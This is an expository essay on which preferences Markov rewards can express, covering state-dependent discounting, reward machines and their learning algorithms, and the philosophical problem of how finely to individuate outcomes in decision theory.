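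The couple's utility is a case of the exponential function 1 − e^(−αx), where x is a plain sum of rewards. Skalse and Abate list this function among the most common models of risk aversion. A step that adds r to the sum has a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a multiplier of e^(−αr), so the recursion can express a kind of risk aversion that a plain sum can't. The recursion works for the exponential function but not for the square root because a person with exponential utility feels the same about a gamble however much she has already won.

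Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one more condition, path-obliviousness, for goals like winning at chess, where only the result counts. It doesn't suit gymnastics, where the performance also counts. Under this condition, two lotteries are interchangeable in comparisons if they lead to the same final states with the same probabilities. If all states are reachable from some starting state, the utility of a history must be φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ, so every round trip is worth 0. The commuter who cares only about where she sleeps fits this form. Her reward is 1 for every move from Office to Home and −1 for every move from Home to Office, without discounting, and her state doesn't need to include a clock.

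| Conditions on preferences | Utility of three steps | A preference that fits, but not in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility axioms | Any function of the three | Both dishes every day |
| Memorylessness as well | r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃ | The best meal last |
| Additivity as well | r₁ + r₂ + r₃ | As many sunny days as possible |
| Path-obliviousness as well | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | |

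### A discount that depends on the state

Programs in reinforcement learning usually apply the same discount at every step, which none of these axioms requires. Pitis shows what a constant discount excludes with a walker who follows a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. She can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50 to her, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Jumping down is worth less if she delays:

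- From the middle path, jumping at once is worth 80, and after one more step 70.
- From the high path, jumping twice in a row is worth 70, and after one more step 60.

With a constant γ, a step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. The first is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever would be better than staying on the high path forever, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30, but they should be worth 0 and 50.

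There is no conflict if the discount can vary. For example, each step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, and each step on the middle path a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875. Staying high is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying in the middle is worth 0. Taking one more step before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 on the high path and 0.875 × 80 = 70 on the middle path, as required.

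Pitis derives such a multiplier from seven axioms. Four are versions of the expected-utility axioms. The other three are that plans that produce the same behaviour are equally good, that the agent ranks plans for tomorrow the same way today and tomorrow ("dynamic consistency"), and that what happens after n steps matters less and less as n grows.

The multiplier may exceed 1 at some steps. Suppose that each time the walker tries to stay on the high path, she has an even chance of slipping to the middle one, where her best plan is worth 80. If the multiplier on the high path is 1.2, her value v satisfies v = 25 + 1.2 × (½v + ½ × 80), so v = 182.5. Staying on the high path forever would have infinite value, but she is certain to slip eventually.

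Pitis proves that for any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have a best policy, and any constant discount γ below 1, some reward function makes that policy optimal and gives it the correct value. The errors introduced by a constant discount are in the ranking of worse policies.

### Combining goals with different discount rates

Two goals can each fit a Markov reward with a constant discount when their combination doesn't. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with γ = 0.5, since most of its pleasure is immediate. Work is worth 0.3 a day with γ = 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

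- Play forever: 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00
- Work forever: 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00
- Play today, then work forever: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20
- Play for two days, then work forever: 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if she repeats the calculation tomorrow, she will again decide to start the day after. She ends up playing forever, the worst plan of the four. As with the traveller's single lap, no Markov reward can make the best plan strictly best.

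The problem affects any two goals with different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, given enough plans to choose from. Pitis assumes that the combined preference is indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good for each goal. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. Compare two plans that begin with the same action, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in their values for the two goals from the second step on. At the first step, their combined values differ by w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂. If the combination is itself a Markov reward with discount γ, this difference must also equal γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂). Plans that differ only on the first goal (d₂ = 0) give γ = γ₁, and plans that differ only on the second (d₁ = 0) give γ = γ₂, so the two goals must have the same discount factor.

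Pitis solves this by multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor after each step. With a common discount of 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day, falling from 0.5 on the first day to about 0.28 on the second. She therefore plays on the first day and works on every later one. The reward for play depends on how many days have passed, so the state must include a clock. If the discounts also depend on states and actions, the clock must be replaced, and one number per goal is enough to do so.

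Under this solution, her preferences on the first day determine what she does on every later day. On day 100 she would still prefer to take the day off and start work on day 101, but the fading weight on play means that she works. Pitis regards this as a strong case against using dynamic consistency to choose a long-run policy, and suggests letting the weights drift back towards the person's current ones. In one variant, she gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. If she keeps 90 per cent of the inherited weight each day, she plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By her first-day preferences this is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.2.

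### Is the reward hypothesis settled?

The theorems establish which preferences a Markov reward can express. Whether those preferences include everything we call a goal depends on whether a rational agent may reject an axiom, and some axioms are easier to reject than others.

The courier firm that limits its expected accidents can violate independence. Suppose the limit is one a year, plan A makes 10,000 deliveries with one expected accident, and plan B makes 20,000 with two. The firm prefers A because B breaks the limit. But if a coin toss will decide whether the firm operates at all this year, plan B has 10,000 expected deliveries and one expected accident, which is within the limit, and plan A has half as many of each. The firm now prefers B, which violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar example and argues that the firm has a worse problem, which is that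 it goes back to preferring A once the coin has landed and it is to operate.

The paper's treatment of risk is less convincing. It considers an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance, attributes the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggests that a larger state would remove it. But such an agent also violates independence, which a larger state would not fix. With a penalty of three times the variance, the agent prefers a certain return of 2 to a certain return of 1. If we mix each equally with 0, the first gamble scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the second 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the preference reverses.

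Pitis questions the starting point, preferences over histories. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend, meets nobody and gets home five minutes early. This history is better than the careful one if we consider only what happened. To rank it lower because of what could have happened, we have to know how the driver would have reacted to an oncoming car, which the history doesn't contain. Pitis therefore applies the axioms to pairs of a state and a plan.

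Computing the reward "received" in the hypothesis also takes some memory. When a designer supplies the reward, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has the designer multiply it by all the earlier discounts before passing it on. The agent only has to add up what it receives, but the same step yields different rewards on different occasions, and the designer has to keep track of the running product of discounts.

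Temporal γ-indifference and memorylessness are the easiest axioms to reject. The family that wants both fish and pasta in a day loses nothing by violating them. It has a consistent utility function over days, so nobody can money-pump it, and its cook only has to remember what was served at lunch. If the state at dinner includes what the cook served at lunch, the preference satisfies memorylessness, because dinner after fish and dinner after pasta are then different states.

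## How do reward machines express rewards that depend on the past?

A reward machine is a finite automaton (a device with a fixed number of internal states) that tracks only the facts about the past that the reward depends on, such as what the family's cook served at lunch. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as a way to write non-Markovian rewards, which depend on earlier events that the environment's current state doesn't record.

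### States, labels and rewards

The designer first lists the events that matter, such as "at the coffee machine". A labelling function L then gives the set of events that are true in each state of the environment. The reward machine itself has three parts:

- A finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀.
- A transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the present one and the latest label.
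- A reward function δᵣ, which assigns a Markov reward to each pair of machine states. In the simplest machines this is a single number.

When the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, the machine moves from u to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and the agent receives the reward that δᵣ assigns to (u, u′) for that move.

We can treat the pair (s, u) as the state. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise. The resulting process is called the product of the environment and the machine. Its probabilities and rewards depend only on the current pair and the action, so it is an MDP with a Markov reward. Every policy for the product has the same expected return there as in the original problem, so an agent that sees s and u needs no other memory.

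Adding a record of the past to the state in this way is called state augmentation. It means that whether a reward counts as state-based depends on what we include in the state.

### Coffee for the office

Suppose a robot works in a corridor of three cells, with coffee in the left cell and an office in the right one. It starts in the middle cell and can move left or right, but moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. The robot gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the office carrying coffee, and nothing at any other time. The environment's state records only which cell the robot is in.

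A deterministic, memoryless policy always leaves the middle cell in the same direction. If the robot goes right, it never gets coffee. If it goes left, it gets coffee but can never carry it past the middle. All eight such policies therefore earn 0. The best memoryless policy goes left or right from the middle cell with equal probability, and with γ = 0.9 its expected return is about 0.57.

A reward machine for this task needs three states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (carrying coffee) and u₂ (delivered). The coffee label moves it from u₀ to u₁, and the office label moves it from u₁ to u₂ with a reward of 1. Every other transition has a reward of 0. The table shows the best move and its value in each of the nine product states.

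| Machine state | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | Never occurs | Go left, 0.81 | Go left, 0.729 |
| u₁, carrying coffee | Go right, 0.9 | Go right, 1 | Never occurs |
| u₂, delivered | Any move, 0 | Any move, 0 | Any move, 0 |

Two of the states never occur because the machine changes state as soon as the robot arrives. We find the values by working backwards. From the middle with coffee, going right earns 1. From the left cell with coffee, the robot is one step further away, so the value is 0.9 × 1. From the start it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best policy goes left from the middle in u₀ and right from the middle in u₁, which no rule based on the cell alone could do.

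The cook's machine also needs three states: nothing served yet today, fish served at lunch, and pasta served at lunch. In the 2018 definition, labels depend only on the new environment state, which doesn't record the dish. The cook's machine therefore needs one of the later definitions, which let a label depend on the whole move, including the action.

A reward machine needs only two states to represent the goal of the writer who wants a reader every year for a thousand years, if the environment records the year and whether anyone read the book. One state means that every year so far has had a reader, and the other means that at least one year has not. The reward is 1 if the machine is in the first state at the end of the thousand years.

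### Rewards written as sentences

The idea of building such a memory automatically predates reward machines and goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996). In one of the paper's examples, a robot should get a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it. The paper attaches rewards to sentences in a temporal logic about the past, with operators for "previously", "once", "always so far" and "since". A designer can write, for instance, "coffee arrives now, somebody has asked for it, and none has arrived since they asked". A designer can also combine several sentences into a graded reward, so that coffee earns more if it comes one step after the request than three steps after.

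For each sentence, their algorithm works out what must have been true one step earlier for it to be true now. It repeats this until it has every condition that could affect a future reward, and then splits each state into versions according to which conditions hold. Suppose the agent is rewarded when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. If P and Q are the only facts in the environment, there are four original states. The two where Q is false each need two versions, depending on whether P was true one step ago. The two where Q is true each need four, because the reward also depends on whether P was true two steps ago, so there are 12 states in total.

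The number of versions of a state can grow exponentially. To reward the agent whenever P was true exactly n steps ago, the state must record whether P was true at each of the last n steps, so ten steps require 1,024 versions. Bacchus and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the task rather than from their algorithm. When the algorithm creates unnecessary versions, a standard method for shrinking finite automata can merge them.

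A sentence that is either true or false may also give a learner very little guidance before the task is complete. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use a quantitative temporal logic, in which sentences can be satisfied to a degree, to produce rewards throughout the task.

### Learning from what would have happened

Bacchus and colleagues wanted to plan in a known environment, while Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted an agent to learn in an unknown one. Toro Icarte's group observed that a programmer usually has to write the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

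Their method adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The adapted version, QRM, keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. After a move from s to s′, the agent works out which reward and next machine state would have followed from every machine state u, and shifts each estimate Qᵤ(s, a) towards

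reward + γ × the largest Qᵤ′(s′, a′) over the next actions a′.

One experience therefore updates the values for every machine state, including those the agent wasn't in. Suppose the robot's estimates all start at 0 and each update replaces the old estimate completely, which is safe here because chance plays no part. The robot then makes five moves:

1. It goes right to the office without coffee and gets nothing. But this move would have earned 1 with coffee, so the value of going right from the middle in u₁ becomes 1.
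2. It goes left, back to the middle.
3. It goes left again and picks up coffee.
4. It goes right to the middle. The value of this move in u₁ becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
5. It goes left again. The value of this move in u₀ becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The robot has now learned the best policy from the start, although it has never delivered coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on the product states would have learned nothing from these moves, because every reward was 0.

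Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that each QRM update is equivalent to a Q-learning update in the product. QRM therefore converges to an optimal policy in finite environments, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Each move also updates the estimates for every task. In an office with three tasks, whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, each move updates 13 sets of estimates, so a robot that passes the office on patrol learns something about delivering coffee.

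This works only if the machine state does not affect how the environment behaves. If a full cup slowed the robot down, the robot could not learn from a move without coffee what the same move would do with coffee. Whether the cup was full would then have to be part of the environment's state.

A longer paper by the same group, *Reward Machines* (2022), also uses the machine for reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide the agent without changing which policy is best. Suppose we give u₀ a potential of 0.64, u₁ a potential of 0.8 and u₂ a potential of 0, and add γ × (new potential) − (old potential) to every reward. Picking up the coffee then gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.08, carrying it back to the middle gives −0.08, and delivering it gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With discounting, the total is 0.08 − 0.072 + 0.162 = 0.17, which is the original 0.81 minus the starting potential.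 Shaping subtracts the same 0.64 from every policy's return, so their ranking stays the same. By contrast, a plain bonus for every visit to the coffee could make the robot stay there.

### Tasks that need a longer memory

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. A machine with more states can also express rewards that depend on which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches. Regular expressions can describe sequences, alternatives and loops, but not unlimited counting.

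Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) test a task of this kind in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has to keep visiting cell A until it changes to B, with probability ½ after each visit, and then visit cell C as many times as it visited A. A finite machine has fewer states than there are possible numbers of visits to A, so two different numbers must leave it in the same state. It then can't reward the correct number of visits to C in both cases. In practice the loss may be small. A machine with just over twenty states can count to ten, and would fail only when A needs more than ten visits, which happens about once in a thousand episodes.

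A pushdown reward machine adds a stack, a list in which only the top item is accessible. The machine can add an item for each visit to A and remove one for each visit to C. The product state must then include the stack, so there may be infinitely many product states.

The stack is more useful when there are many possible histories. In another of their tasks, the agent has to find treasure in a maze and retrace its path exactly. There are more than a trillion sequences of up to 20 moves in four directions, and a finite machine would need a different state for each one it had to distinguish. But on the way back, the agent needs to know only the latest move it hasn't yet reversed, which is on top of the stack. A policy that uses only the top item has to distinguish five cases: four directions and an empty stack.

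Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. An agent that saw the whole stack learned the task only in the smallest maze, while one that saw only the top item learned it in all three. An agent that used ordinary Q-learning and a machine with numerical counters also succeeded only in the smallest maze. It had to encode the whole path as a number, which grew exponentially with the path's length.

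They also compared a pushdown machine with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then other balls in an order that depended on the first eight. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the machine succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode, while the recurrent network never learned the task. But the designers had built into the machine which events mattered and how to store them, so the result shows how much that information helps. It doesn't show that recurrent networks can't hold such a memory.

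### When nobody supplies the machine

An agent can also infer a machine from the rewards it receives. It starts with a guess, learns a policy with QRM, and collects any sequences of labels and rewards that contradict the guess. A constraint solver then finds the smallest machine that fits them, and the process repeats.

In the corridor, the robot might first guess a one-state machine. This guess fails once the robot has reached the office both with coffee, earning a reward of 1, and without coffee, earning no reward. A two-state machine can then fit the evidence until the robot has both returned to the office empty-handed and brought a second coffee, with no reward either time. After that, the smallest machine that fits has three states.

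Noise in the rewards disrupts this method. Suppose a miner sells gold for about 1 and platinum for about 1.1, with prices that vary daily. An ordinary machine gives the same reward for the same sequence of labels, so it either can't fit the data or grows by adding states to explain chance variations. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, replaces each fixed reward with a probability distribution. Its algorithm accepts a machine if every observed reward is within a known distance of the mean the machine predicts. Matching the means is enough because two machines with the same mean rewards have the same optimal policies.

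The method fails if one source of noise can hide another. For example, if one reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and another between 0.1 and 0.2, the permitted distance is 0.5. A machine that predicts a mean of 0.5 for both therefore fits all the data, although the second reward's mean is 0.15.

Both algorithms still need someone to supply the labels. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the machine's transitions and rewards together with a neural network that turns raw observations into symbols, training the whole system to predict the rewards the agent received. They tested it on navigation tasks, using either the agent's coordinates or 64 × 64 pixel images, with five runs for each task and method. Their method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, especially when the agent had to avoid certain objects. Allowing 30 machine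 states instead of 5 made little difference. However, they gave the system the correct number of symbols, five, which a designer facing a new task might not know.

A reward machine can also be generated from a description in ordinary language. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the machine and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to supply the labels. They generated ten machines for each of 12 tasks, such as visiting coloured shapes in order. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to one written by an expert.

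Labelling was harder because a single false report of coffee can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. With an error rate of 2 per cent per step, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is about 64 per cent. The machine's record of the past can be wrong, like the musician's memory of having played her song. The agent that Parac and colleagues train keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it using the labels' known error rates and facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't open.

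In a simulated robot task, closing a drawer and a window and then locking both, this raised the agent's success rate to 53 per cent of episodes, from 16 per cent when it treated every label as correct. With perfect labels it succeeded in 97 per cent. The best method without a reward machine succeeded in 10 per cent. These learning tests used reward machines written by experts, so they don't measure how well the whole process works from a description alone.

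### Memory for the reward and memory for the task

A reward machine stores what is needed to calculate the reward. An agent that can't see the whole environment may need to remember much more than that. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) studies a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a machine with one state can produce it. To reach the goal reliably, though, the agent has to remember which steps were safe.

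The researchers trained five kinds of neural network with memory and one without, with ten runs per setting. The five with memory succeeded in only 14 to 20 per cent of episodes. They then added a bonus for observations that were new within the episode. Success rose to 63 per cent for GatedDeltaNet and 56 per cent for RetNet, but stayed below 20 per cent for two older designs, LSTM and GRU. The bonus led all of the networks to explore, but the older designs apparently could not retain enough of what they found.

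In a different task, the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it until it reached a junction, where it chose between two directions. The reward depended directly on that object, and the agent needed to store only one bit. LSTM, GRU and RetNet did no better than chance without the bonus, and succeeded in 91 to 98 per cent of episodes with it.

More frequent rewards helped only when they were for progress. On the invisible path, a reward for each step of progress raised RetNet's success rate from 16 to 75 per cent without any bonus. When the researchers instead rewarded agents just as often for re-entering cells they already knew, all five networks with memory fell to 7 per cent or less. With a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path and no bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero. The penalty didn't change the best policy, since an agent that knows the path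 never incurs it, but the agents learned to stay on cells they already knew to be safe.

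## If the past can always be written into the state, does the distinction survive?

A reward machine adds a few facts about the past to the state, but we could also add all of them. If the state is the whole history so far, the final state sₙ is the history h, and setting u(sₙ) = U(h) turns any utility over histories into a final-state utility. No two paths then lead to the same state, so the theorem about final states excludes no policy. If the state records nothing, there is only one final state and every final-state utility is constant.

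The claim that an agent cares only about states therefore means nothing until we say what a state includes. The traveller who pays to go round three cities and ends up where she started can't be maximising a utility over just her final city and her money, provided she likes money. But she may well be maximising a utility over her city, her money and whether she has ever been to Berkeley.

### Nobody returns to the same San Francisco

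In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo points out that the state of the real world already includes such records. The traveller returns to San Francisco slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories, so she is in a different state, F′, from the one she left, F. Since nobody faces exactly the same choice twice, no series of choices can show that someone's preferences over states are inconsistent.

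In everyday life we ignore most of these differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent. Strictly, though, the second offer leads to a new outcome, in which the person has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. Ngo says we also ignore the exact pattern of static on a television, but no axiom prevents an agent from caring about the static more than anything else.

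Nor can we simply leave memories out of the state, because a trip to gather information would then look inconsistent, as we saw earlier.

Ngo concludes that we would have to classify outcomes by the features people consider important, excluding any that extend over time, and that the usual coherence arguments don't support this classification. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead ask how goal-directed an agent is, which is openly a matter of judgement.

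One might object that memories can disappear. A program could make the trip and then have its memory restored from a copy made before it left. Ngo allows for such cases but says that anyone who relies on them must also deal with reversible physics.

### What erasing leaves behind

If the laws of physics are reversible, each complete microscopic state of a closed system has only one possible past. Burning a letter then doesn't destroy the information in it, but scatters it into the ash, smoke and heat. Let B(x) be the history we get by running the laws backwards from the final microstate x. Setting u(x) = U(B(x)) turns any utility over histories into a utility over final microstates. The last microstate of the writer's thousand years would settle whether her book had a reader every year, although nobody could ever work it out. (Ngo bases the point on quantum mechanics, where it strictly applies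 to the whole multiverse.)

Ngo replies that expectations about behaviour shouldn't depend on whether physics preserves information about the past. If physicists discovered that black holes destroy information, we wouldn't expect travellers to start behaving differently.

The objection that the past can always be written into the state gives states no advantage over histories. Different pasts never lead to the same microstate, so any agent could be described as caring only about final states. The claim that an agent cares only about final states excludes something only if the world is described more coarsely, and physics doesn't determine which coarser description to use.

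### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers call this problem the individuation of outcomes. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks refusing would be cowardly.

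Maurice's preferences are circular, but they make sense. The circle disappears if we count staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice as two different outcomes. His ranking, from best to worst, is then staying at home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

Filipović contrasts him with Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because his feelings about each company depend on which other company he sees it next to. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. As with the menus discussed earlier, redescribing the outcomes this way can make any circle of preferences transitive.

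*What We Choose, What We Prefer* requires an account of preference to keep the axioms plausible but possible to violate. Dividing Maurice's outcomes more finely helps keep the axioms plausible, but if we may divide Herb's as well, it is no longer possible to violate them.

Broome proposed counting two outcomes as separate exactly when the difference between them could justify a preference. Gustafsson's rule, described earlier, is similar. Herb can't count his two Fiat outcomes as separate, because the other options on offer don't affect his return.

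This restores some content to the axioms, but it requires a theory of which preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself and preferences only have to be consistent with each other. Mamou explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) that Broome meant to show that this position is unstable. Its supporters must either accept that some individual preferences are irrational or admit that transitivity rules nothing out.

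Broome's rule is also hard to apply. Filipović takes it to allow Maurice's distinction if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, but Mamou takes it to forbid the distinction. In Filipović's variation, Maurice stays at home watching a documentary about mountains and feels silly for having refused to see real ones. Whether we may count this as a separate outcome depends on whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, but we can't settle that without first deciding whether it is reasonable for Maurice to care about feeling silly.

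The most serious problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour is that people also act on unreasonable preferences. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, imagines someone who prefers x to y although rationality requires her to be indifferent. She will choose x and even pay for it. Under Broome's rule, her utility function must give x and y the same value, so we would have to say that she fails to maximise utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks it makes more sense to say that she maximises utility but has an irrational desire. An agent obsessed with television static would likewise act on its obsession, however unreasonable we thought it.

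Schwarz therefore puts no substantial limits on how we divide outcomes, and accepts that expected utility theory then predicts no behaviour on its own. In his view, the theory is meant to guide agents in pursuing whatever goals they have. To predict what they will do, we also need to know something about those goals.

### A choice Maurice cannot make

The philosopher James Dreier tried to keep Hume's view without making transitivity empty. Shah later said that basically all the technical content of his essay on coherence was in Dreier's 1996 essay on rational preference.

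Maurice's revised ranking implies that he prefers staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never choose between these two, because refusing the mountains makes staying at home cowardly. According to Dreier, he can still imagine the choice, and if he finds he would prefer the mountains, his preferences are intransitive after all.

Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too. Herb only has to say that he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and given his feelings, this may even be true.

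Gustafsson suggests a way to turn Maurice's imaginary choice into a real one. Maurice can reasonably care about being a coward, but not about which alternative he turned down, and he can be offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home where staying at home isn't cowardly. Suppose he climbed the same mountain last week, so that even he wouldn't think it cowardly to skip it this time. His ranking implies that he will stay at home. If he goes climbing anyway, cowardice was not the explanation.

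We can't do the same with Herb, because when he chooses between Fiat and Volkswagen, the alternative to Fiat is never Renault. So we can get a testable prediction from Maurice's description but not from Herb's, and we can see this without judging whether either man's feelings are reasonable.

### Fixing the description first

Mamou argues that decision theory always takes a description of the outcomes for granted, and that choosing the description requires a separate theory. The description should include everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are intransitive if we describe three outcomes and transitive if we describe four, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. If we chose the description and tested the preferences in one step, we could blame every inconsistency on the description.

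Filipović replies that Herb does care which shares he sees side by side, so a description that includes everything he cares about will make his preferences transitive. We therefore have to separate the two steps and also commit to a description before we see the choices it is supposed to explain.

Economists often do this by assuming that people care only about a few things, such as the money they receive. Schwarz calls this approach "localism" in an earlier essay, *Localism in decision theory*. He grants that it can give a simple, highly predictive model, but only in limited conditions, because people also care about things like fairness and integrity. If we want to restrict desires, he suggests, we could instead rule out bizarre ones, such as wanting a number of dollars divisible by 217.

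Filipović suggests that requirements like transitivity apply only in some domains. An investor who wants only returns should perhaps have transitive preferences between shares, even if someone choosing a holiday need not.

A description fixed in advance may leave out something important. If we predict that the traveller cares only about her city and her money, and she pays for the circuit, the prediction has failed. We can then suggest that she enjoys trains or wants a tan, but the trip that prompted this suggestion can't also confirm it, so we need new observations to test it.

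### Counting the memory

How much of the past we have to add to a description of the state depends on the agent's preferences. Two histories that end in the same state need separate versions of that state if the agent would rank some futures differently after one than after the other. The family's dinner needs two versions, one for after fish and one for after pasta, which takes one bit of memory. The person whose utility is the square root of her winnings needs a version for every total, because her attitude to gambles changes with each. For whole-dollar totals up to 1,000, that takes ten bits. With exponential utility she would need no extra memory, because her attitude to gambles would be the same at every total.

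The distinction between states and histories then becomes a matter of degree, measured by how many bits about the past must be added to the state. That number depends on the description of the state we start from, but once we fix that description, the number still differs from one agent to another.

We have to count bits rather than variables, because a single number can record an entire history, as the café customer's return did when its digits listed all her drinks. Suppose she orders tea or coffee every day, every day looks the same to her, and we watch her for a week. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences of drinks. We give her k bits of memory, which has 2ᵏ possible states, and a Markov reward that may depend on the memory state and the drink. If one policy is strictly best, it is deterministic and depends only on her memory, so her drinks start to repeat once her memory returns to an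 earlier state.

| Memory added | Weeks that can be strictly best, out of 128 | Alternating between tea and coffee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Excluded, except as a tie |
| 1 bit | 6 | Allowed, and predicted to continue after 3 days |
| 2 bits | 48 | Allowed, and predicted to continue after 5 days |
| 3 bits | 128 | Allowed, and predicted to continue after 9 days |
| The whole history | 128 | Allowed, but never predicted to continue |

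With one bit of memory, she can always have the same drink, switch once after the first day, or alternate. Each pattern can start with tea or coffee, which makes six possible weeks. If she has tea, coffee and tea on the first three days, only alternation fits, so we can predict all her later drinks. With three bits, every day of the week can have its own memory state, so a single week can't refute the hypothesis. Nine days of alternation would still let us predict the tenth day's drink, because her memory must have repeated a state by then. If her memory can hold the whole history, no amount of observation lets us predict her next drink.

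### When the café runs out of tea

We can't infer what a memory records from its size. The customer may remember her last drink and want a different one, or she may keep track of odd and even days and want tea on the odd ones. Each explanation needs one bit of memory, and both fit her choices equally well as long as she alternates.

Suppose the café runs out of tea on the fifth day, when she was due to have it, so she has coffee for the second day running. On the sixth day she will order tea if she wants a change from her last drink, or coffee if she goes by the calendar. A utility over whole histories can fit either choice, and we can use it to predict her choice only if we already know what she does after a shortage.

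If she orders tea, we could still make the calendar explanation fit everything she has done by adding a second bit that swaps the odd and even days after each shortage. But it would then need two bits where the other explanation needs one, and we would have added the second only after seeing what she ordered.

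## Is it irrational to let sunk costs, reference points or past plans affect a choice?

A café customer who orders tea because she had coffee yesterday lets the past affect her choice, and people don't usually call that irrational. But economics textbooks call it a fallacy when an investor keeps paying for a failing project because she has already paid so much. They appeal to a forward-looking rule that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. By this rule, an agent should choose the same way in any two situations that offer the same options, with the same possible results and probabilities. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, describe the standard theory of rational choice as forward-looking because it judges actions by their expected consequences.

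State-based utility implies this rule. With final-state utility, the best value an agent can still reach depends on where she is and how much time is left, not on how she got there. With Markov rewards, the return of a whole history after t steps is

rewards so far + γᵗ × return from here on.

The first term is the same for every option still open to her, so it can't affect which is best. A utility over whole histories doesn't have to split up this way, so she may prefer A to B after one past and B to A after another. For agents who maximise expected utility, the rule amounts to the memorylessness axiom.

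The rule allows her to care about more than where she ends up. The traveller who likes trains obeys it, because the ride is still to come when she chooses. The rule also allows her to use the past as evidence, for instance by avoiding a restaurant that once made her ill.

### A bridge that isn't worth finishing

Suppose a landowner has spent 80 on a footbridge and needs to spend 30 more to finish it. Since she started, a new road has reduced the bridge's value to 20. If she stops, her total is −80. If she finishes, it is −80 − 30 + 20 = −90. A forward-looking landowner stops, whether she has spent 8, 80 or 800. But if she also values completion at 15 because the 80 would otherwise be wasted, finishing gives −75 and she continues.

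Her reason for the extra 15 matters. If she simply likes finished bridges, this one is worth 35 to her and her preference is about states. We could ask whether she would still finish the bridge if she had inherited it half-built and spent nothing on it. If she would, the 80 she spent isn't her reason for finishing it.

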